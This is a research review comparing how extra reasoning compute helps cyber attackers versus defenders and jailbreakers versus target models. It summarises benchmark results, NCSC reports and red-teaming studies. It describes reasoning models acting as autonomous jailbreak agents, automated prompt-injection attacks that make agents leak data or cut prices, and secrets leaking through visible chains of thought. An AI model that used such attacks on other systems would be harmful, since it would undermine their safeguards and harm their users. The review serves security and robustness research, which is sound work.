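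Both results could partly reflect which models were tested. The hacking tests included Mythos Preview, which was stronger than any model in the main experiment. In February 2026, AISI estimated that hacking time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software, so progress had been about equally fast in both fields. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, were well above the hacking trend.

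Those estimates depend on the token budget. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the hacking trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Anyone comparing how fast models are improving at hacking and software would need to give them the same budget in both.

In the latest results, two Astra models beat AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals do not explain the difference. But this result compares different models, so it does not show whether extra compute helps them more with hacking than with ordinary work.

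### A paired experiment

The available evidence does not clearly show that exploit-finding gains more from extra compute than other work that a model can check. Its gain per tenfold increase in compute is close to the gains on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and the number of tokens it needs grows with task length much as it does for software tasks. Exploit-finding gains much more than medical advice without tools, as the feedback view predicts. The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for exploit-finding, and the flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro shows that good automatic tests do not guarantee large gains.

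A direct test would give one model pairs of tasks from the same programs, one to exploit a known security flaw and the other to fix an unrelated bug or add a feature. The model would need to succeed equally often on both sets at the smallest budget, and the tasks would need to take people about equally long. Both sets would also need the same agent framework, feedback and instruction to keep going. The model's safeguards would have to be off so that refusals did not count as failures.

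ExploitGym would be a good starting point for this comparison. It includes 520 flaws from 161 open-source projects, with the source code and a working test environment for each, so researchers would mainly need to add ordinary programming tasks.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra budget helped with hacking tasks but not meaningfully with defensive ones. It recommends using completed runs to calculate what the score would have been at lower limits, rather than doing a separate run for every budget. One run of 100 million tokens can then supply a whole curve of score against budget. This works as long as the model isn't told its budget, since a model told it had little time might work differently.

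The experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones. Suppose a tenfold increase in budget turns 12% of tasks of each kind from failures into successes and leaves the rest unchanged. With 12 mathematics problems and 71 hacking tasks, as in the June study, the difference between the two gains would have a 95% margin of error of about ±20 points. With 100 tasks of each kind it would be ±9 points, and with 660 of each, about ±3.5. At the $10 per attempt that AISI reported for runs of up to 50 million tokens, five attempts at each of those 1,320 tasks would cost about $66,000.

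## Cyber attack compared with cyber defence

If extra reasoning favours attackers, it should improve a model's ability to break into systems more than its ability to investigate break-ins. Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson and Yaron Singer compared the two in *Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026). They concluded that more compute improves hacking, but that investigation "does not scale in the same way". Their data somewhat support this, though less strongly than the best-known figures suggest.

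### One agent framework, two kinds of task

Kassianik and colleagues used the same agent framework for attack and defence tasks and changed only the tools. For attack, each model attempted the 39 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench three times. For defence, each model worked through a public Splunk training exercise, searching a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each wrong answer revealed a hint that reduced the points available for that question.

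Every attempt had a spending cap, which the model was not told about. The main result concerns DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Task | Change in cap | Change in score | Doublings of the cap | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (attack) | $0.80 to $2.10 | 76.1% to 86.4% | 1.39 | 7.4 points |
| Splunk (defence) | $2.10 to $4.20 | 73.0% to 73.9% | 1 | 0.9 points |

An increase from 0.80 to 2.10 is log2(2.10 / 0.80) = 1.39 doublings, so the 10.3-point gain for attack is 7.4 points per doubling. Per tenfold increase, the gains are about 25 points for attack and 3 for defence.

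Both estimates are imprecise because they come from so few tasks. The 95% interval for the gain per doubling runs from about 3 to 12 points for attack and from −5 to 7 for defence. The difference between the two estimates is 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about ±7.5, so it could be due to chance.

### Comparing the same budget range

The two comparisons also cover different budgets. Scaling curves usually flatten, so a test that starts at $2.10 will tend to show a smaller gain than one that starts at $0.80.

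DeepSeek did not use the extra money in the larger defensive budget. It spent an average of $0.47 per question under the $2.10 cap and $0.42 under the $4.20 cap, including paid lookups. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 8 of its 93 attempts under the lower cap and 14 under the higher one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would investigate if it did twice as much work.

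A fairer comparison uses the same budget range for both tasks. Kassianik and colleagues rescored completed runs, counting any success that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The difference between that score and the full score is the gain from raising the budget from $0.80 to $2.10.

| Model | Attack score at $0.80 | Gain from extra budget | Defence score at $0.80 | Gain from extra budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
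| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 18.8 points | 91.3% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 10.3 points | 73.0% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 2.6 points | 74.1% | 6.9 points |

A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained 4 points on defence. Its attack runs were capped at $0.75, so any gain from spending more than $0.80 would not have appeared.

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on attack, so its results may only seem to contradict those of the other two models. At the full budget, it succeeded in 110 of its 117 attempts and refused the other seven.

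Opus 4.8, by contrast, had little room to improve on defence. It already earned 91.3% of the defensive points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 percentage points. It gained 2.6, which was 30% of its shortfall. On attack it gained 18.8, which was 42% of a much larger shortfall. The two gains are therefore much closer as shares of the possible improvement than in percentage points.

DeepSeek v4 Flash gives the best comparison because it started at about the same level on both tasks. It gained 10.3 points on attack and nothing on defence, where none of its correct answers cost more than $0.80. This is evidence that reasoning helps attack more than defence, but it comes from one model on 39 attack challenges and 31 defence questions.

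The feedback view could also explain the difference. An agent can usually tell when it has captured a flag, but an agent searching logs may find a plausible wrong answer and not learn that it is wrong until after submitting it. Kassianik and colleagues observed that extra spending on the Splunk questions often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key evidence. Opus 4.8 had the highest defensive score with about 6 tool calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48. Setting GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort raised its defensive score only from 81.0% to 81.4%.

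### Remembered answers and refusals

The Splunk exercise dates from 2017, and some models seem to have learned its answers in training. Given only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%, so the answers are not easy to guess. When Opus 4.8 also saw the answers to earlier questions, as it did in much of the full exercise, its score without tools rose to 74.8%.

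A larger budget cannot improve an answer that a model has already memorised. If Opus had memorised half the answers, its gain of 2.6 points came entirely from the other half, where it would amount to 5.2 points. The measured gain on defence may therefore understate the benefit of extra compute. The same may be true of attack, since the Cybench challenges are also public, but the study reports no similar test for them or for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

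Refusals distort comparisons between models much more than they distort these gains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused, so refusals cannot explain why it gained more on attack.

A larger and less familiar set of investigations would be a better test. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of security logs, and the best model in 2025 scored 0.606 out of 1, leaving plenty of room for improvement. But investigating logs is only one part of defence, and it provides unusually poor feedback.

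### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Several benchmarks separate work on security flaws into detection, exploitation and patching. Detection is useful to both attackers and defenders. Defenders get much better feedback when they patch software, because they can test each patch.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Agents had up to three attempts at each task. In the exploit and patch tasks, they also received details of the flaw. The table compares two pairs of agents that used the same or closely related models in different frameworks.

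| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the researchers' own framework | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking, in the researchers' own framework | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Codex and Claude Code, which are designed for programming, were far better at patching vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In the researchers' own framework, the models were slightly better at exploiting, so the choice of framework determined whether attack or defence appeared to be ahead. Some of the difference may have come from compute, because the researchers' framework allowed only 50 calls to the model.

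GPT-5.5 did better at attack than defence in a newer benchmark with a stricter test for patches. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 real attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. Exploits earned credit according to how much of the original thief's profit they reproduced. A patch had to block the original attack and still allow past legitimate transactions.

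That second requirement made a large difference. GPT-5.5 blocked the attack in 47.9% of cases, but only about half of those patches kept the contract working for its users. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of attacks but passed both tests only 1.1% of the time, because most of its patches also blocked legitimate users. *Cybersecurity AI* found a similar effect in its live contests. Defending agents patched 54.3% of flaws while attacking agents got into 28.3% of systems, but the defenders' advantage disappeared when they had to keep their services running.

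Agents in CyberChainBench could test both exploits and patches repeatedly for 30 minutes, so poor feedback does not explain why patching scored lower. GPT-5.5 also cost about the same for each, at $2.30 to $2.40 per case. A patch had to satisfy two conditions, while an exploit only had to make money. However, the patching tasks were a separate subset of 94 cases, so some of the gap may reflect which contracts they included.

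### Changing the budget or the reasoning effort

None of those benchmarks varied the budget, so they do not show which task gains most from extra reasoning. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) is the closest thing to such a test on smart contracts. EVMbench, which OpenAI released with Paradigm and OtterSec in February 2026, contains 120 flaws that human auditors had found. In the original evaluation, the best agents detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a smaller set. Peng and colleagues repeated the detection and exploitation tasks with two OpenAI models at four levels of reasoning effort.

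| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, detect | GPT-5.2, exploit | GPT-5.3-Codex, detect | GPT-5.3-Codex, exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.2% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Medium | 25.8% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 49.7% |
| High | 28.3% | 23.6% | 22.5% | 41.4% |
| Extra high | 28.3% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 45.8% |

As reasoning effort rose, GPT-5.2 improved slightly at detection and got worse at exploitation. GPT-5.3-Codex did roughly the reverse. The exploitation set has only 24 flaws, so each is worth 4.2 points, and most configurations had a single run. The drop in GPT-5.2's exploitation score between low and extra-high effort amounts to two flaws. These results don't support a large advantage for either attack or defence, but they are too noisy to rule one out.

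Peng and colleagues left out patching because EVMbench's results suggested that it was easy once an agent knew where the problem was. GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. The much lower patching scores in CyberChainBench suggest that how easy patching appears depends on how thoroughly a benchmark checks that the patched contract still works.

Reasoning made a much clearer difference to an attack task in *CyberBinGym* (2026). Agents received a program and its patched version in compiled form, without source code, and had to work out what the patch fixed. With maximum reasoning, OpenAI's Codex triggered the original flaw in 18 of 20 tasks and turned it into a working exploit in 5. Without reasoning, it triggered the flaw in 6 tasks and produced no working exploits. Part of the difference came from failures in using tools, and the paper had no matching defensive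 task. Still, the result suggests that reasoning could make slow patching more dangerous by helping attackers learn from fixes that users have not yet installed.

Patching seems to gain little from large budgets. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluated agents on 213 patching tasks and varied the spending cap from $5 to $25 per task. Far fewer attempts hit the higher caps, but the share of flaws fixed rose only modestly and soon levelled off. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, by contrast, scores were still rising at budgets where the average attempt cost about $10.

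CyberBinGym compares no reasoning with a great deal of it, while PatchBench starts from a budget that is already large, so the jump in the first and the plateau in the second do not show that reasoning favours attackers. Patching also improves considerably at the low end of the range. In *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Python programs, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only five plausible patches when it had to answer in one go. Agents that could run the program, see which tests failed and revise their work did much better, at 26 to 150 times the cost per flaw. The cheapest of these agents produced plausible patches for the most flaws, so access to test results seems to have mattered more than the amount spent on each step.

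Patching may behave like other software repair, since scores on SWE-Bench Pro also flattened. If so, the plateau depends more on the kind of work than on whether it helps an attacker or a defender.

Agents that spent more were not consistently better at finding flaws either, according to *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026), which examined 200 attempts by four agents to find and trigger known flaws. About 60% of the tokens went on locating and understanding the relevant code and working out how to trigger the flaw, and these stages were also the main causes of failure. The study compared different agents, so it does not show whether a larger budget would help any one of them.

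### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated defence was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, from 2023 to 2025. The contest offered $29.5 million in prizes and attracted 42 teams, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system. Each team built a system that had to find and patch flaws in real software without human help once the contest had started.

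The organisers gave these systems good ways to check their work. A system earned points for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that triggered the flaw (*PatchIsland*, 2026). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes a patching task based on the contest, in which the system receives a triggering input, the source code and scripts that test whether the program still works.

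*SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, concluded that the systems could find and patch flaws in real software at scale but were not yet reliable. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *OSS-CRS* that all seven finalists' systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After the researchers adapted the winning system to run on other computers, it found ten previously unknown bugs in open-source projects. In *PatchBench*, however, the contest's specialised systems did worse at patching than general-purpose agents using the same model.

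The contest is evidence that defenders can automate the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it. It does not show whether extra reasoning helps defenders more than it helps attackers, because it had no attacking side and did not test the same system at several budgets.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent programs originally built for authorised security testing, which NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* calls "agentic offensive frameworks". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined these programs with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

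The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools were faster and cheaper than people working without them, searched more exhaustively, and learned immediately from failed attempts. Within minutes, they could find a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

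This pattern fits Irregular's argument that cheap AI makes more targets worth attacking. It fits less well with Withers's argument, which is about attackers who spend heavily on a few targets. Most of what the NCSC describes could come from running a modest model against many targets, without long reasoning about any of them.

This evidence is biased, however, because defenders are most likely to notice noisy attacks. An intruder who used a lot of compute to plan a quiet attack might not appear in the reports. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

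Defenders are also using AI on a large scale. Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review, chief executive Richard Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The later rise in attacks doesn't necessarily contradict this, because many relied on exposed keys and unprotected services, which software patches do not fix.

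The NCSC nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more in the short term. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, said that autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can let an agent experiment on someone else's network and accept that it will sometimes crash a server, whereas a company that lets an agent change its own network suffers any damage the agent causes. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. This difference in how freely each side can use its models would exist even if extra reasoning improved attack and defence equally.

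A rise in attacks can't be used to measure the effect of reasoning because it has too many possible causes. Within a few months, new tools became available, capable models became cheaper and more criminals learned to use them. To isolate the effect of reasoning, investigators would need records of which model each attacker used, how many tokens the model used on each target and which attempts failed. Model providers hold some of these records for attacks that go through their services. If attackers ran open models on their own computers, investigators would usually have to seize those computers to get the records.

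## Finding jailbreaks and resisting them

When one AI model tries to jailbreak another, researchers can give extra thinking time to the attacker, the target or both. In most experiments so far, they have given it only to the target.

Many of these experiments use a related attack called prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. To resist it, a model mostly has to work out who an instruction came from. The rules for this are often clearer than those for judging whether an answer would do harm, which a model has to do to resist a request for harmful information.

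### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models instructions for jailbreaking. Each then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, trying to get them to answer 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers could not check all of this guidance for accuracy.

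The overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. That figure counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. Suppose each pairing had an independent 9.4% chance of breaking a given request. By the retry formula, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.094)^36 ≈ 97%.

The results for single attackers vary widely, and even in these, a request counts as broken if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply. So the headline figure does not mean that a typical attacker usually breaks a typical target.

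| Attacker | Requests broken on at least one target | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 |

The targets differed just as much. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the 70 requests (2.86%) across all four attackers, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

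Hagendorff and colleagues' 2025 preprint did not test a non-reasoning model as an attacker, so it could not show that reasoning was responsible for the attacks' success. The 2026 journal version added one, DeepSeek-V3, with the same instructions. Only 4 of the 900 replies it obtained received the top harm score, and the average was 0.885. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

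The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, and R1's average harm score was about twice as high, which gives the conclusion some support. But Qwen3, also a reasoning model, did worse than V3. R1 and V3 also had different training, and neither version of the study varied how long an attacker thought.

Some of the attackers' failures had little to do with skill. R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and then refused to continue. Qwen3 often confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It also tended to reveal its plans to the target, which helped the target block the attempt. This disclosure slightly supports the private-planning argument, though it happened by mistake rather than in a controlled comparison.

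The attackers' success also depended heavily on the researchers' instructions. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem able to succeed. With full instructions, attackers mostly used strategies the instructions suggested. Conversations of more than ten turns did not raise the success rate.

Adding a fixed reminder about refusing harmful requests to every message the target received lowered the average harm score about as much as replacing R1 with V3. With the reminder, R1's average score on ten requests was 0.855, slightly below V3's score without it. The researchers did not test whether the reminder also made the targets less helpful.

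### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The researchers first retrained the attackers not to refuse the task, which separates skill from willingness better than Hagendorff and colleagues could. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers counted the best result from four attack methods.

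They compared success rates with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against any one target, success depended on the capability gap, meaning how far the attacker was ahead of the target or behind it. If s is the success rate, the curve has the form

log(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × gap.

The gap is the difference between the two models' MMLU-Pro scores after the same log-odds transformation. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve separately for each target. With invented values of a = 0 and b = 2, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds 50% of the time. If the attacker scores 62% on MMLU-Pro and the target scores 82%, the gap is about −1 and the success rate falls to 12%. If the target instead scores 92%, the success rate falls to 2%.

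This curve shows the effect of switching to a different model, not of giving the same model more time to think. Reasoning models appeared only as targets, not as attackers. A stronger attacker may know more or understand people better, and extra thinking time wouldn't necessarily provide either advantage.

Attackers' success was also more closely related to their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than to those in science and mathematics. Longer thinking gives especially clear gains in mathematics, so it may improve a model's benchmark score more than its ability to jailbreak other models.

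Safety training can also matter more than general capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety tuning.

### More attempts and better feedback

An attacker can also use compute to make more attempts. Jailbreak success depends strongly on how much compute is used this way, yet many comparisons of attack methods do not control for it, according to *Fair ASR* (2026). Studies also differ in what they count as a success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three recent Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

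Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 seem to help the attacker less than the retry formula implies. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model, that a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, so some situations must have resisted nearly every attempt.

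Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded even without those safeguards. The two settings differ in much more than thinking, so the comparison does not show that thinking made the model easier to attack.

*GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), comes closest to measuring the effect of an attacker's extra compute, though it is mostly about prompt injection. In one experiment, the same attacker model made either independent attempts or sequential ones, where it could see the target's response to each attempt before making the next. Success rose with the number of attempts in both cases. For the same number of attempts, the attacker did better when it could learn from earlier ones, especially when it made many attempts.

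The feedback view predicts this, and another of their results also supports it. GPT-5.5 was about as good as human attackers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, but it did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them.

Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-5.5 to find attacks and called the result GPT-Red. They gave GPT-Red and the original GPT-5.5 ten tasks that involved tricking a coding agent into leaking data, and plotted each model's successes against the total tokens it used. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Extra tokens therefore helped GPT-5.5 little on the harder tasks, even though it could test its attempts. With only ten tasks and three runs per model, the shape of the curves is uncertain.

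GPT-Red also benefited from practising in private. It refined an attack against a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used the attack on the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of longer thinking by the attacker. The number of attempts doesn't measure how much the attacker thinks between them, and a total token count includes tool use and further attempts as well as thinking. An attacker that thought twice as long before each of ten attempts might do better or worse than one that made twenty.

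### Longer thinking by the target

In experiments in January 2025, OpenAI varied the thinking time of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the models were instructed to solve arithmetic problems and ignore planted text meant to make them give a wrong answer. In another, they answered questions using web pages that contained planted instructions. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models thought for longer.

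In some of the arithmetic tests, attacks became more successful when the model went from very little thinking to slightly more, and began to fail only when it thought for longer. OpenAI's explanation is that with very little thinking, the model could not work out what the attacker wanted, which in one case was for it to multiply the correct answer by seven.

OpenAI also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to produce prohibited content, without knowing how much thinking the model was doing. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each of five levels of thinking, then tried those attacks at the other levels.

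| Level of thinking | Average attempts per success | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacks from other levels that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

Between the lowest and highest levels, the chance that an attempt would succeed fell from about 9% to about 4%, which an attacker could have offset by making about twice as many attempts. The estimate is also rough. With 20 successes per level, the difference of 11.6 attempts per success has a margin of error of about ±11 if attempts were independent.

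Longer thinking gave little protection against an automated attacker seeking harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. OpenAI attributed this to ambiguity in the rules, because the attacker could often find a version of the request that the rules did not clearly forbid. The judge might still count the answer as harmful, even though the model had arguably followed the rules.

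In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 open-weight reasoning models. They used budget forcing to raise the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens (2.2 orders of magnitude). The table gives approximate results for two models.

| Attack | Model | Resisted at 100 tokens | Resisted at 16,000 tokens | Gain per tenfold |
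|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% | 18 points |
| Extracting a secret from the model's instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% | 9 points |
| Direct harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The first two tests gave the models explicit instructions about what to ignore or protect. Wu and colleagues believe thinking helped because it gave the models more chance to notice and apply those instructions. The harmful requests came with no explicit rule.

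The gains on the first two attacks are of the same order as the 11 or 12 points per tenfold increase that AISI measured for hacking and mathematics. The results aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues tested much smaller models and started their range at 100 tokens, barely enough for a model to restate the problem.

Longer thinking can help a model respond safely to harmful requests when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on harmful requests that it had to piece together from a long text. The model responded safely in 27.0% of cases at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At low effort, most unsafe responses occurred because the model failed to recognise the assembled request as harmful.

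These results are consistent if there are two separate difficulties. One is working out what a message would really lead the model to do, and longer thinking helps with that. The other is deciding whether the rules allow it. If the rules are unclear, thinking longer may not lead to a better decision.

### When longer thinking makes the target weaker

In other experiments, thinking made models easier to attack. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) compared models with thinking mode on and off, and for almost all of them, jailbreaks succeeded more often with it on. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports a similar result for prompt injection against Alibaba's Qwen-Flash. Turning thinking on raised the success rate of one simple attack from 33% to 66% in a banking scenario and from 12% to 16% in an office scenario.

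The second study suggests that thinking made the model better at carrying out the attacker's instructions but not at noticing that they were malicious. This resembles the early rise in OpenAI's arithmetic tests. Thinking helps a model complete whatever task it has accepted, so it helps the attacker if the model accepts the attacker's task before checking where the instructions came from.

The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused an attack than when they complied with it. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning about safety causes refusal, because a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

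Some of the apparent disagreement comes from small samples. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that one attack succeeded against GPT-5 mini 76% of the time at low reasoning effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests, the margin of error on that 8-point difference is about ±17 points, so thinking could have helped a lot or done moderate harm. In June 2026, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* still called the interaction between jailbreaks and thinking models an important open direction for research.

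An attacker may also try to shorten the target's thinking. OpenAI found one such attack that worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer can watch for it because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to detect.

Longer thinking is a clearer liability when the attacker can read it. Most commercial services hide the chain of thought, but anyone running an open-weight model can see all of it. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests and counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the secret or the harmful material, whatever the final answer was. On this measure, longer thinking consistently made models less safe. One model based on DeepSeek-R1 resisted about 90% of prompt injections with 100 tokens of thinking but less than 20% with 16,000. On direct harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 points.

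The retry formula explains why. If each token has at least a 0.01% chance of revealing something it should not, a chain of 100 tokens has at least about a 1% chance of doing so, and a chain of 16,000 tokens has at least about an 80% chance.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a password succeeds as soon as it appears in the reasoning, but one who wants an email assistant to forward a document gains nothing until the assistant sends it. The second kind of attack becomes more dangerous when a model uses tools while it is still reasoning, since it may act before it has finished checking its instructions. Wu and colleagues also point out that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal reasoning that its developer has hidden.

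This conflicts with oversight, because a developer wants its own monitor, but not an attacker, to read the chain of thought. A company that runs a model as a service can hide the chain of thought from attackers while still monitoring it, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

### Training a model to resist

Thinking may protect a model only if its training has given it some resistance. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* calls this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. A model can apply a rule only to an input it can interpret, and an attack may make the input too unlike its training data to interpret. Training on similar attacks would then make later thinking more useful.

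*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested this with models that read images. An attacker altered each picture slightly to mislead the model. The researchers repeated a protective instruction up to five times, both to emphasise it and as a crude way to add compute, and counted how many rounds of adjustment the attacker needed to succeed.

| Earlier training against such attacks | Rounds needed without the instruction | Rounds needed with five repetitions | Increase |
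|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 times |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 times |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 | 2.5 times |

The model that started out most resistant gained the most, both in number of rounds and as a multiple of its starting figure. A second test, in which the models wrote out their reasoning before classifying 200 altered images, was less conclusive. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the heavily trained model and by 6.5 for the untrained one. Only the heavily trained model's gain was statistically significant at the level the researchers chose, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Images are also a special case, because an attacker can change them in ways people barely notice.

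If the hypothesis is right, extra thinking will widen the difference between well-defended and poorly defended models. The hypothesis could also explain some of the conflicting results for text, since researchers have tested models with very different safety training.

Published figures for recent OpenAI models show large improvements in jailbreak resistance, probably due more to training than to thinking time. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, the thinking version resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the instant version did worse than its own. These figures compare different models rather than different effort levels.

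Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Tested at roughly the same high reasoning level as earlier models, GPT-5.6 gave in to fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts in one set of scenarios held out of training. On one difficult class of attacks, it resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-Red also generated most of these tests, so the results may overstate how well a model trained on its attacks resists others. However, GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

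In this case, a better attacker helped the defender. OpenAI could run as many attacks with GPT-Red as it wanted, then train the next model to resist the successful ones before release. Outside attackers can search for attacks in a similar way, but they cannot retrain OpenAI's models.

### The cost of attack and the cost of training

Older research compares how much attackers and defenders gain from extra compute when the defender uses it for training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The attackers were search algorithms that looked for text to add to the input, so they did no reasoning.

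Howe and colleagues asked how much attack compute it took to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender spent more on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

attack compute ∝ (training compute)^k,

with k below 1 for every model size they studied. If k were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. In these tests, doubling both budgets therefore favoured the attacker.

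The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues did not find a model that large, and their largest models are small by current standards.

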